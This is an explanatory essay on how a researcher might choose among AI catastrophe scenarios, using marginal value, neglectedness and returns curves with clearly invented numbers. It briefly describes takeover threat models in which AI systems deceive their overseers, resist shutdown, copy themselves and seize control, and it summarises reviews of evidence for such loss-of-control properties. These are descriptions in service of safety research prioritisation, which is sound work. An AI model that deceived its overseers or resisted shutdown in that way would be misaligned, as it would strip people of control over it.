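# Scenario importance and the marginal value of one more AI safety researcher

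## Scenario importance and the value of one more researcher

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into four areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, keeping control of them after release, and preparing society for failures that still occur. The field includes both testing whether a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen and studying how to interrupt an AI system that resists being switched off.

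Much of this work has a particular story behind it about how things go wrong. Such a story is a scenario, or threat model: a specific account of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a slide talk, splits a threat model into two parts, an account of how people come to build very powerful AI and an account of how that AI then brings about disaster. Three scenarios come up again and again:

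- In a takeover, AI systems with goals of their own deceive the people in charge of them and then seize control, fairly suddenly.
- In deliberate misuse, an AI system does exactly what its operators want, and they want something terrible, such as a permanent dictatorship.
- In gradual disempowerment, nobody seizes anything, but AI replaces people in one role after another until economies and governments no longer need them or respond to them.

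People have to choose among scenarios because the work differs. A method for catching an AI system that lies to its developers does little against gradual disempowerment, where no system need lie at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which introduced the concept, write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process. They ask for substantially different research, for instance on how to estimate the influence people have already lost. Sometimes progress on one scenario may even worsen another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a would-be dictator can only use a powerful AI system that reliably does what he wants, so the better researchers get at preventing takeover, the more useful AI may become to him. (The paper treats this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances and needs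 empirical study.)

They also have to choose without knowing which scenario, if any, is right. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that there are signs of danger, but mostly from artificial test settings. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about newer ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two versions of the gradual scenario, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

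Expert opinion doesn't settle which scenarios are most likely. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the intergovernmental report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. For numbers across several scenarios, one has to go back to August 2020, when *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* polled 135 safety and governance researchers and got 75 replies. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on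 a scale from 0 to 6. They had seen none of today's systems, so the percentages are out of date.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends looking for plans that hold up across several possible futures, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting yields reliable predictions. That may suit an institute or a government, but a single researcher mostly has one job at a time and so has to pick which future to work on.

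### The argument from importance

A natural way to pick goes like this: scenario A matters more than any other, so I should work on scenario A.

People do seem to set priorities by importance. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* reports that importance tends to govern how effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money) choose among broad causes. This is one writer's impression, but much of the research on scenarios encourages the same habit by assessing how credible each scenario is. *Threat Model Literature Review*, for example, weighs up accounts of AI catastrophe to help prioritise research projects. Researchers do need to know how credible a scenario is, but they need to know other things too.

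The argument from "this scenario matters most" to "I should work on it" leaves out a necessary premise, that an extra person adds most where the stakes are highest. The difference one more person makes depends on what everyone else has already done, so the scenario's importance alone doesn't determine it.

The problem with the premise is that people tend to do the best work first. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter in the career guide by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares this to picking low-hanging fruit. The result is diminishing returns, where each additional researcher adds less than the one before. 80,000 Hours considers this the norm for broad problem areas, but allows for exceptions in fields with fewer than about 100 people.

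A newcomer would indeed add most to the most important scenario if every scenario had the same number of researchers and was equally easy to make progress on. The same would be true if each researcher completed the same share of the problem no matter how many had come before. But effort isn't spread evenly. According to the 2020 survey, one of its five scenarios, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, had received far more scrutiny than the other four, even though respondents gave all five similar odds. Scrutiny is only a rough proxy for headcount, but a newcomer choosing by probability alone would have missed this large difference in attention.

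A researcher can think a scenario is very important and still work on something else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI takeover as a major challenge that gets less attention than it should, but mostly leaves it aside because others already discuss it well. The paper thus separates the importance of a topic from the value of one more contribution to it, whether or not leaving takeover aside was the right choice.

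### Four quantities

To keep them apart it helps to have exact definitions.

Importance is the probability that a scenario is the real one, multiplied by the value of averting it. If a scenario has a 10% chance of being real, and averting it would be worth 800 on some scale, its importance is 80. General frameworks for comparing problems usually leave the probability out of the definition. For example, Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, defines importance as how much better the world would be if people solved all the problems in an area. The definition for scenarios has to include the probability because averting a catastrophe that was never going to happen has no value.

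Total value, V(n), is the value of everything that n researchers achieve on a scenario. It equals the scenario's importance times the share of the problem they solve. V(n) is an expected value because nobody knows in advance what research will achieve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* also uses expected value, scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in the problem.

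Average value is V(n)/n, the total divided by the number of people.

Marginal value is V(n+1) - V(n): the total with one more person, minus the total without them.

Somebody deciding where to work needs the marginal value, because it measures the difference their joining would make. People can easily use the average by mistake. In a discussion of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a commenter objected to a calculation that divided the whole field's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. The commenter noted that if 1,000 people have some chance of success, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance, so the second 500 add less than their per-head share.

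### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe no actual scenario, and the point is only to see how the quantities behave.

Scenario A has an importance of 80, and 400 researchers work on it. Scenario B has an importance of 20, and 40 researchers work on it. In both scenarios, each doubling of the number of researchers solves another 5% of the problem. So adding 10 researchers to a group of 10 solves as much of the problem as adding 200 to a group of 200.

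This pattern is called logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argues that it is a good first approximation for any field with many dissimilar problems, though it breaks down at the very beginning and very end of a field's life. 80,000 Hours also considers it the most plausible and most widely used shape. Other shapes are possible and would change the figures.

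In symbols, log₂(n) is the number of doublings it takes to get from one person to n people, so log₂(8) = 3. Counting from the first researcher, the total values are

V_A(n) = 80 × 0.05 × log₂(n) = 4 log₂(n)

V_B(n) = 20 × 0.05 × log₂(n) = log₂(n)

One more person in A, going from 400 to 401, adds 4 × log₂(401/400), or about 0.0144. In B, going from 40 to 41 adds log₂(41/40), or about 0.0356. People often use the slope of the curve at the current headcount instead of the exact step because the algebra is simpler. The slope is 4/(400 × ln 2) = 0.0144 for A and 1/(40 × ln 2) = 0.0361 for B, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The two figures for B differ slightly because, in a group of 40, even one more person flattens the curve a little.

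| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 80 | 20 |
| Researchers | 400 | 40 |
| Share of the problem solved | 43% | 27% |
| Total value | 34.6 | 5.3 |
| Average value | 0.086 | 0.133 |
| Marginal value (slope) | 0.0144 | 0.0361 |

A is four times as important as B, yet a newcomer adds 2.5 times as much in B. The 2.5 is easy to trace. A's importance counts in its favour by a factor of 4, its headcount counts against it by a factor of 10, and 10/4 = 2.5. (In the standard framework for comparing problems, the division by headcount is the job of the neglectedness term.)

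Average value also favours B here, but only by a factor of about 1.5, which understates the gap in what a newcomer adds. Under this formula the average is always ln(n) times the slope, so it overestimates a newcomer's contribution by a factor of about 6 in A, the larger field, and about 3.7 in B. The average is too high because it credits every newcomer with an equal share of the easy early discoveries, which other people have already made.

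Another weakness of the average is that it depends on how much the first researcher contributed, which nobody knows. Since log₂(1) = 0, the formula counts that contribution as zero. Cotton-Barratt's version of the law adds a constant, and he expects the approximation to fail at the start of a field. If the first person on each scenario solved 5% of it alone, the averages would rise to 0.096 for A and 0.158 for B. The marginal values would not change, because the early contribution is there whether or not the newcomer joins.

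### How many people should move

Given that B is the better choice for a newcomer, one might conclude that the people working on A should all leave. They shouldn't. Every person who moves makes B a bit more crowded and A a bit less so, and the gap closes. The best split of the 440 people is the one at which a further move in either direction gains nothing, so the two marginal values must be equal:

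4/a = 1/b, with a + b = 440

which gives a = 352 and b = 88. At that point one more person adds about 0.0164 in either scenario. The correction moves 48 people, or 12% of those working on A. Most of the researchers stay on the more important scenario, four for every one on B.

Overshooting would be costly. The table below gives the combined total value for several ways of dividing the same 440 people.

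| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Combined total value |
|---|---|---|
| 439 | 1 | 35.1 |
| 400 | 40 | 39.9 |
| 352 | 88 | 40.3 |
| 220 | 220 | 38.9 |
| 1 | 439 | 8.8 |

An even split does worse than the starting one, and sending nearly everyone to B does much worse. The best split gains only about 0.4 over the starting one, or 1% of the total. A field can be close to the best overall allocation even when one person's choice within it makes a difference of 2.5 to 1.

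The same reasoning works for any number of scenarios. If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of headcount solves the same share of the problem in every scenario, marginal value is proportional to importance divided by headcount. That ratio is equal across scenarios when headcounts are proportional to importance. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI safety still neglected?* applies the rule to whole causes: if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as the risk of engineered pandemics, and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources. In the example, A has 80% of the combined importance but 91% of the people, so A has too many people and B too few. If every scenario already had its proportional share, a newcomer would add the same amount anywhere, so knowing which scenario mattered most wouldn't help them choose.

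The calculation is slightly different for someone entering the field, because a newcomer doesn't take anybody away from A. If all 400 people working on A stay there, B remains the better choice until it has 100 people. The next 60 entrants should therefore go to B, and later entrants should split four to one in favour of A.

Fairly ordinary disagreements about the inputs can reverse this answer. Both scenarios above assume a tractability of 5%, where tractability is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in effort solves. If each doubling of effort solved only 2% of B, the two marginal values would be equal. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems differ less in tractability than people often suppose, but a 100-fold range is still much wider than the 2.5-fold difference between 5% and 2%.

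Importance can also change which scenario a newcomer should choose. With ten times as many researchers on A as on B, A has to be ten times as important for a newcomer to add equally in both. Estimates of importance vary enough to make this possible. In the 2020 survey, the middle half of respondents put the probability of the hostile superintelligence scenario anywhere from 5% to 20%, a fourfold range in probability alone. Somebody who accepted every other number in the example but thought A four times as likely would give it an importance of 320. One more researcher would then add about 0.058 in A and 0.036 in B, so that person should join the 400 researchers on A.

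## Neglectedness as the correction for crowding

Scenario B was the better choice for a newcomer because the calculation divided importance by headcount. That step comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, which funders and career advisers use to compare whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. Neglectedness is the inverse of crowding. It measures how large one more unit of effort is relative to the effort already there.

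### From three questions to a formula

The framework originally had no arithmetic. In 2013 GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, was looking for causes to recommend to large donors. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) planned to ask of each cause what the problem is, what might help, and who else is working on it. He wanted causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability, so a small budget alone didn't qualify a cause.

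The formula came a year and a half later, from someone who hadn't set out to produce it. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, asked what an extra dollar is worth when it goes to a research problem and nobody knows how hard the problem is. In his model the solution arrives all at once, and each doubling of total spending is equally likely to bring it, up to some limit. Call the spending so far z, the limit y, and the probability of a solution before the limit p. The next dollar then solves the problem with probability

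p / (z × ln(y/z))

If k is p/ln(y/z) and B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the expected benefit is kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that these factors match the informal criteria of importance (B), tractability (k) and neglectedness (1/z). He took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust, but the evidence is fairly weak because the 1/z follows directly from assuming that each doubling is equally likely to succeed.

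He also worked through a rough example, using a version that divides by annual spending instead of total spending to date. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion research, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. Then each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit, or 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), where 4.6 is ln(100).

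80,000 Hours turned the idea into a scoring system. It used to rate tractability, which it calls solvability, on a qualitative scale. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that it then redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry credits Cotton-Barratt with this definition.

### How the units cancel

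In the quantitative version each factor is a ratio:

- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort per extra person.

Multiplied together, they give

(good done / share solved) × (share solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person) = good done / extra person

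"Share solved" and "% increase in effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving marginal value. This is the chain rule from calculus. If V is total value, X the share solved and n the headcount, then dV/dn = dV/dX × dX/d(ln n) × 1/n, because a small change in ln(n) is a small proportional change in n.

For A and B the factors look like this:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
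|---|---|---|
| Importance (good done if the whole problem is solved) | 80 | 20 |
| Tractability (share solved by 1% more effort) | 0.072% | 0.072% |
| Neglectedness (increase in effort from one more person) | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Good done per extra person | 0.0144 | 0.0361 |

One more person is a 1/400 increase for A and a 1/40 increase for B, which gives the third row. In the example, each doubling of effort solves 5% of the problem, so 1% more effort solves 0.05 × log₂(1.01), or about 0.072%, which is the tractability figure. Dividing 5% by 100 gives 0.05%, which is too low because the first few people in a doubling solve more than the last few. Using 0.05% would make both answers about 30% too small, though B's would still be 2.5 times A's.

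### Why tractability can stay fixed

The product is true by definition, so it holds whatever shape the returns have. If returns are logarithmic, tractability is also constant. Adding 1% more people to A solves about 0.072% of the problem, whether the headcount goes from 400 to 404 or from 4,000 to 4,040. The neglectedness term then contains the whole correction for crowding, so someone can estimate tractability once and update only the headcount as people come and go.

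Under other returns curves, tractability changes along with neglectedness as a group grows. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) illustrates this with linear returns, where every researcher contributes the same amount. Suppose each person solves 0.1% of a scenario. In a group of 400, 1% more effort means four more people, who solve 0.4%. In a group of 800, it means eight more people, who solve 0.8%. Tractability doubles and neglectedness halves, so a newcomer still adds 0.1%. Using the tractability measured at 400 people for the group of 800 would wrongly imply that a newcomer adds half as much.

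According to 80,000 Hours, tractability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a prediction about the future. But the formula for k contains only the logarithm of how much work might still be needed. That logarithm is 4.6 if the limit is 100 times the effort so far, and 9.2 if it's 10,000 times. Two people with these estimates would disagree a hundredfold about the work needed but only twofold about tractability, provided they agree on p. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other factors as long as the problem might be easy. He makes an exception for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, where p is close to zero.

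### Other ways to split the product

Some people prefer to use only two factors, importance and tractability. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* attributes to a critic, Halstead, the view that neglectedness is best understood as one of the things that determine tractability. Tractability then means the share of the problem that one more person solves, which is 0.018% for A and 0.18% for B. Multiplying these shares by the importances, 80 for A and 20 for B, gives the same marginal values as before.

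This version has the advantage of assuming nothing about the shape of returns. If a research lead knows that one more engineer would finish a particular tool, she can estimate the tool's value without counting the people in the field. But few people can say what share of "preventing AI takeover" one more researcher would solve. They may find it easier to guess what doubling the field would do and then look up how many people are in it. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* defends keeping the three factors separate because all of them are needed to determine cost-effectiveness when returns diminish. Both versions give the same answer if used correctly, and the choice between them depends mostly on which quantities a person can estimate.

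MacAskill and colleagues address a different part of the calculation, the value of a lasting change in the world. They multiply its significance (average value per unit of time), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (what fraction of that duration depends on the action). In their example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods and would have existed in the middle two anyway. An action that adds the first and last periods therefore adds 1 + 8 = 9. Multiplying the three factors gives the same total, since the added periods have an average value of 4.5, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2.

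All of this helps to estimate importance. Contingency measures how much of an outcome depends on the progress, without accounting for how many people already work on the problem or how much progress one more would make. It can be mistaken for a correction for crowding because it involves estimating what would have happened anyway.

For that second question MacAskill and colleagues suggest a replacement for neglectedness, which they call leverage. They first take the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem, from start to full solution. Leverage is the progress that one more unit of work makes now, divided by that average. With linear returns it is always 1, so there is no longer a tractability figure that drifts upwards as people join. (Leverage in this sense has nothing to do with the more common sense of the word in debates about scenarios, where it means the expected difference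 that a given effort makes if a scenario turns out to be the real one.)

At 5% per doubling, completely solving either A or B takes 20 doublings, or about a million researchers. Leverage is then about 189 for A and 1,891 for B, the same ten-to-one ratio that neglectedness gives. But calculating leverage requires an estimate of the total work needed, and the million-researcher figure extrapolates to the end of a field's life, where the logarithmic approximation is least reliable. Leverage suits problems where the total work is known, but for AI scenarios the headcount is much easier to estimate.

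### Four misuses

The simplest mistake is to drop the neglectedness term, which makes A look four times as good as B. The remaining product also has the wrong units. It measures good done per percentage increase in effort, and a 1% increase means four people for A and less than half a person for B.

The effect can be large in real cases. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and gets roughly 100 times as much research funding. If deaths measured importance, and both fields were equally tractable with logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would do about 12 times as much good in tuberculosis research as in cancer research. Leaving out neglectedness would put cancer ahead by eight to one. Coefficient Giving now gives importance more weight than it used to and will fund crowded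 causes that are important enough, which is consistent with the formula.

Someone can also count crowding twice, by rating tractability with the question "how much could one more person achieve here?", which already takes crowding into account, and then dividing by headcount as well. In the example, B would seem 25 times as good as A instead of 2.5 times. A similar mistake is possible with Karnofsky's early criterion. Looking for causes with little funding relative to their importance already takes importance into account, so multiplying by importance counts it twice.

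Work that helps with a problem unintentionally can also be counted twice. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, for example, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort under neglectedness, and gives ageing a lower solvability score because others have already tried many of the promising approaches. Adding all biomedical researchers to the headcount while keeping the lower solvability score would penalise ageing twice for the same work.

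People sometimes add scores that they should multiply. Adding is correct on 80,000 Hours' scales because they are logarithmic, with two extra points meaning ten times as much. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, which is why Effective Altruism Concepts can describe the total as a sum of scores. With ordinary ratings, the ranking produced by adding can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose A and B are both rated 5 for tractability, while A is rated 1 for neglectedness and B is rated 10. If importance is scored out of 10, A gets 8 and B gets 2, so B wins by 17 to 14. If importance is scored out of 100, A gets 80 and B gets 20, so A wins by 86 to 35. Multiplying the ratings puts B ahead by 2.5 to 1 on either scale.

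On the logarithmic scales, B leads by about 0.8 points, because it gains 2 for having a tenth of the people and loses 1.2 for having a quarter of the importance. 80,000 Hours calls a difference of 3 points or less a close call and is reasonably confident only at 4 or more, which is a hundredfold gap. But its scores cover very different problems, and it considers comparisons more robust when the problems can be measured by the same standard. Two AI scenarios usually can be, so smaller differences between them may be meaningful.

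The last mistake is the most likely one for people already convinced that AI safety matters. They learn that the field as a whole is neglected and apply that rating to whichever scenario they prefer. If A and B both count as "neglected" because both belong to AI safety, the neglectedness terms cancel and the comparison falls back on importance. The result is the same as dropping the term, except that the person believes they have included it. The field's small size is a good reason to choose AI safety over a more crowded cause, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a scenario with 400 researchers and one with 40.

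80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Breaking this rule can also make a small scenario look better than it is. Pairing the combined importance of A and B (100) with the headcount of B alone makes B look five times as good as it is. The same rule applies to sub-scenarios. One can always define a sub-scenario that only two people study, but it will have only a small fraction of the original importance.

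### Do few researchers mean easy gains?

Using the formula correctly doesn't establish that a small headcount indicates a good opportunity. That inference holds only if early work is more productive than later work and the headcount is small for some reason other than the problem being less promising than it looks.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, disputes the first premise, partly on algebraic grounds. If nobody works on a problem, one more person is an infinite percentage increase, so tractability is undefined. The essay also argues that, because the middle terms cancel, any quantity could take their place, even the number of dragons in Westeros.

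The division by zero is real, but it affects only empty fields, where one can skip the percentages and estimate directly what the first person would achieve. It's also true that cancelling terms add no information, but they are useful when people can estimate them. Combining a guess about what doubling a field would achieve with a headcount gives an answer that few people could guess directly. People have no way to make a similar guess about dragons.

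A more serious objection is that some problems yield almost nothing until they are completely solved. The essay's examples include eliminating an infectious disease and getting "friendly AI" right, if any deviation from perfection would still be disastrous. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally. The small number of people working on the problem is then no guide to the value of the next hour.

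The objection succeeds if people know roughly how much work is required. In Cotton-Barratt's model they don't, and the expected returns diminish even though all the value still arrives at the end. Going from 40 to 80 years of research is as likely to reach the solution as going from 400 to 800, so each year of work in the first case is ten times as likely to be the one that reaches it. This is the better model for AI takeover for now, because nobody knows how much work it would take to prevent one. It would be the wrong model for a task with a known minimum cost, such as delivering a vaccine to billions of people, where doubling a budget of $1 million achieves next to nothing.

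*Against neglectedness* also points out that returns diminish faster on some problems than on others. A large problem has more sub-problems at every level of difficulty, so the easy ones last longer. The essay predicts that returns will fall far more slowly in building a system of global governance than in eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. By this reasoning, a large field can have more easy work left than a small one.

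The three-factor product can accommodate this if someone estimates importance and tractability separately for each problem, but it can't justify an argument from headcount alone. The essay's author reports several conversations in which people dismissed climate change by saying little more than that it isn't very neglected. In a reply below the essay, 80,000 Hours said that its overall judgement already ranked AI safety and climate change in the same order as a naive use of the framework would, but closer together. The criticism is therefore fair when applied to people who judge problems by neglectedness alone, but less damaging to the formula.

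The essay's remaining objection is that researchers aren't interchangeable, and that differences between them may outweigh any effect of crowding. 80,000 Hours replied that it scores personal fit, or how productive a person would be on one problem compared with another, as a separate factor of up to 100-fold. In the formula, this factor multiplies a particular newcomer's contribution and doesn't change the correction for headcount.

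### A small headcount as evidence

The other premise fails when the people already in the field have chosen well between scenarios. Suppose everyone working on A and B has the same values and information, and each goes where they would add most. They will end up at the best split, with 352 on A and 88 on B. B is then four times as neglected as A, but a newcomer would add no more there, so headcount no longer predicts marginal value. A third scenario with nobody on it would probably be empty because even its first researcher would add less than the next one on A or B, so the most neglected option would be the worst.

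The formula still gives the right answer for all three scenarios, because B's lower importance offsets its smaller headcount. The scenarios do, however, contradict the rule of thumb that less crowded is better. Applying the rule only to scenarios of equal importance and tractability might fix it, but the newcomer would have to rely on their own estimates of both. If other people know something the newcomer doesn't, their absence is a sign that those estimates are too high.

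A headcount shows where the next researcher would fall on the returns curve. If 40 people work on B, the next one is the 41st, whatever the reason for that number. A low headcount counts in B's favour in this respect, but it may also mean that people looked at B and judged it hopeless. That is evidence that the curve itself is lower, and it can sometimes outweigh the benefit of having fewer people on B.

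This can reverse a decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a newcomer thinks there's a 50% chance that B is as tractable as the example assumed and a 50% chance that nothing can be done about it. The expected value of joining B is then half of 0.0361, or 0.018, which still beats 0.0144 for A. Now suppose a headcount as low as 40 is four times as likely if B is hopeless, because well-informed people would have stayed away. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is tractable drops from 50% to 20%, and joining B is worth about 0.007, half as much as joining A. The two options would be about equal if the low headcount were only 1.5 times as likely when B is hopeless. If people choose their scenario for reasons unrelated to tractability, the headcount is not evidence about tractability, and B stays ahead.

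80,000 Hours estimates that ageing accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, yet few institutes work on it, partly because many scientists think it's very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It adds that trying something new is a useful test, because a problem nobody has worked on may be easier than people believe.

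Experts' pessimism can also be out of date. Coefficient Giving says that a cause that looks intractable in its second year may look tractable by its fifth, and cites its early support for the movement to build more housing in American cities, which later won major reforms. It also found that lead poisoning, which kills over 1.5 million people a year, attracted only $10–15 million in philanthropic funding a year, even though workable remedies existed. After authorities in Bangladesh acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%. These examples show that a neglected problem can turn out to be tractable and that it takes an investigation to find out, but they are successes chosen by the funder itself, so they don't show how often this happens.

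The best reason to give little weight to other people's absence from an area is that they want different things. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that if you care about something X times as much as the average person, you should expect X times as much impact from working on it, by your own standards. In the example, if everyone else treats B's importance as 10 instead of 20, they will split 391 to 49 between A and B, and a newcomer who values B at the full 20 will add twice as much by working on B as on A.

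This defence works well for AI safety as a whole. 80,000 Hours believes that society badly undervalues future generations, which would explain why few people work on preventing extinction even if the work is promising. The defence is harder to apply to the choice between two scenarios. Researchers on A and B mostly care about the same catastrophe, and many of them have thought about both scenarios. Differences in values therefore explain less of the gap between 400 and 40 researchers, and differences in judgement may explain more.

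A scenario may also have few researchers for reasons other than intractability. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether a topic is new or lies between two disciplines, since academia tends to overlook such topics. Gradual disempowerment fits that description fairly well because it spans AI research, economics and political science. A shortage of people trained in all three would keep the headcount low even if the problem were quite tractable. Before taking a small headcount as a sign that one more researcher would add a lot, a newcomer could ask a few people who considered working on the scenario why they chose something else.

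## How quickly extra researchers add less

Scenario B's 2.5-to-1 lead over scenario A depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With the same importances (80 for A, 20 for B) and the same headcounts (400 and 40), other returns curves give very different answers:

| Share of the problem that n researchers solve | Where a newcomer adds more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n (linear) | A | 4 to 1 |
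| Proportional to √n | A | 1.26 to 1 |
| Proportional to log n | B | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 − 0.99ⁿ (independent search) | B | 9.3 to 1 |

Each row assumes that both scenarios follow the same curve and differ only in importance and headcount. Under linear returns, headcount makes no difference, so only importance matters. Under square-root returns, having ten times as many people divides a newcomer's contribution by √10, or 3.16, so a fourfold advantage in importance shrinks to 4/3.16, or 1.26.

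In the last row, each researcher has a 1% chance of finding the solution, independently of everyone else. A newcomer makes a difference only if everyone else fails. The chance of that is 67% with 40 people and 1.8% with 400, so the newcomer adds 20 × 0.01 × 0.67 = 0.134 in B and 80 × 0.01 × 0.018 = 0.014 in A. But a 1% chance per person also gives A's 400 researchers a 98% chance of success, which is hard to believe of any AI scenario. If the chance per person is 0.01%, almost nobody's work is redundant, and a newcomer adds 3.9 times as much in A as in B. At about 0.38%, a newcomer adds the same amount in both.

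Many curves between linear and logarithmic have the form nᵃ, where the exponent a is 1 for linear returns and 0.5 for the square root. The slope of nᵃ is proportional to nᵃ⁻¹, so the ratio of a newcomer's value in A to that in B is

(80/20) × (400/40)ᵃ⁻¹ = 4 × 10ᵃ⁻¹

The ratio equals 1 when 10¹⁻ᵃ = 4, so the break-even exponent is a = 1 − log₁₀(4), or about 0.40. A is the better choice when a is above this value, and B is better when a is below it. As a approaches zero, the ratio approaches its value under logarithmic returns.

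An exponent of 0.40 means that doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by about 32%. So a newcomer who thinks doubling the number would raise output by at least a third should join A. For other pairs of scenarios, the break-even exponent is 1 − ln(importance ratio)/ln(headcount ratio). With the same headcounts, it would be 0.70 if A were twice as important as B. If A were ten times as important, it would be zero, and joining A would be better for any positive exponent.

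### Why returns diminish

The usual explanation for why extra researchers add less is that people start with the most promising projects. The people best suited to a field may also tend to join it early, which would make latecomers less productive on average, even on equally good projects. But a particular newcomer may be better suited to the work than most of the people already there.

Duplication is a separate cause of diminishing returns. If a scenario has 100 equally good projects and each of n researchers picks one at random, the expected share of projects that somebody works on is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same curve as for independent search. Forty researchers would cover about 33 projects, because some would pick the same one. If they told each other their plans, they would cover 40, and returns would be linear up to the hundredth researcher. A newcomer who first finds out what others are doing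 can avoid much of this loss.

Researchers also need resources that may not grow with their numbers, such as mentors and computing power. If output is proportional to √(people × computing), doubling only the people raises output by 41%, while doubling both doubles it. When mentors are scarce, a person who can supervise others adds more than an average newcomer.

### The case for logarithmic returns

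These reasons explain why returns diminish, but not how quickly. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of effort is equally likely to bring the solution, which would make returns logarithmic. He defends this assumption for problems where people can't guess even the order of magnitude of the work required, such as writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, he suggests that there should be no amount of work X for which one is more than 30% confident that the problem requires between X and 10X.

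Someone this uncertain spreads their probability widely over a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same distance. Unless they have a specific idea of how the solution will come about, the distribution is probably smooth too, and so roughly flat over any short stretch. If it's exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, the chance of success by the time people have put in z units of work is

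ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of success is then 25% by 100 researcher-years, 50% by 1,000 and 75% by 10,000. Each additional 25 percentage points takes ten times as many researcher-years as the previous 25.

Cotton-Barratt gets a similar answer without the simplifying assumption of a flat distribution. If people know so little about a problem's difficulty that their beliefs have no natural scale, the difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail towards very hard problems. The chance that the next unit of work succeeds is then α/z, where z is the work already done and α describes how thick the tail is. Under either distribution, this chance is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done.

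The argument for logarithmic returns weakens as people learn more about the problem. If any solution includes a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work, the first 1,000 units can't succeed by themselves, and much of the probability of success may lie just above 1,000. If people know a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units, the probability distribution has a spike at that point. Returns around the spike aren't logarithmic, though they may be at lower levels of effort.

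An AI scenario contains many problems, so a model of one problem isn't enough. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields by assuming that the problems' difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Under these assumptions, each tenfold band of difficulty contains about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

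Cotton-Barratt tested this with a simple simulation of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers divided their effort equally among the unsolved ones. Under logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort should halve the marginal return. In the simulation it fell by a factor of only 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 and would put A ahead. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic prediction. He suspects that the slower decline with 100 problems is mostly an artefact of researchers running out of problems, since real fields tend to generate new questions. But his third assumption could easily fail for AI scenarios, where one discovery might matter more than all the others together.

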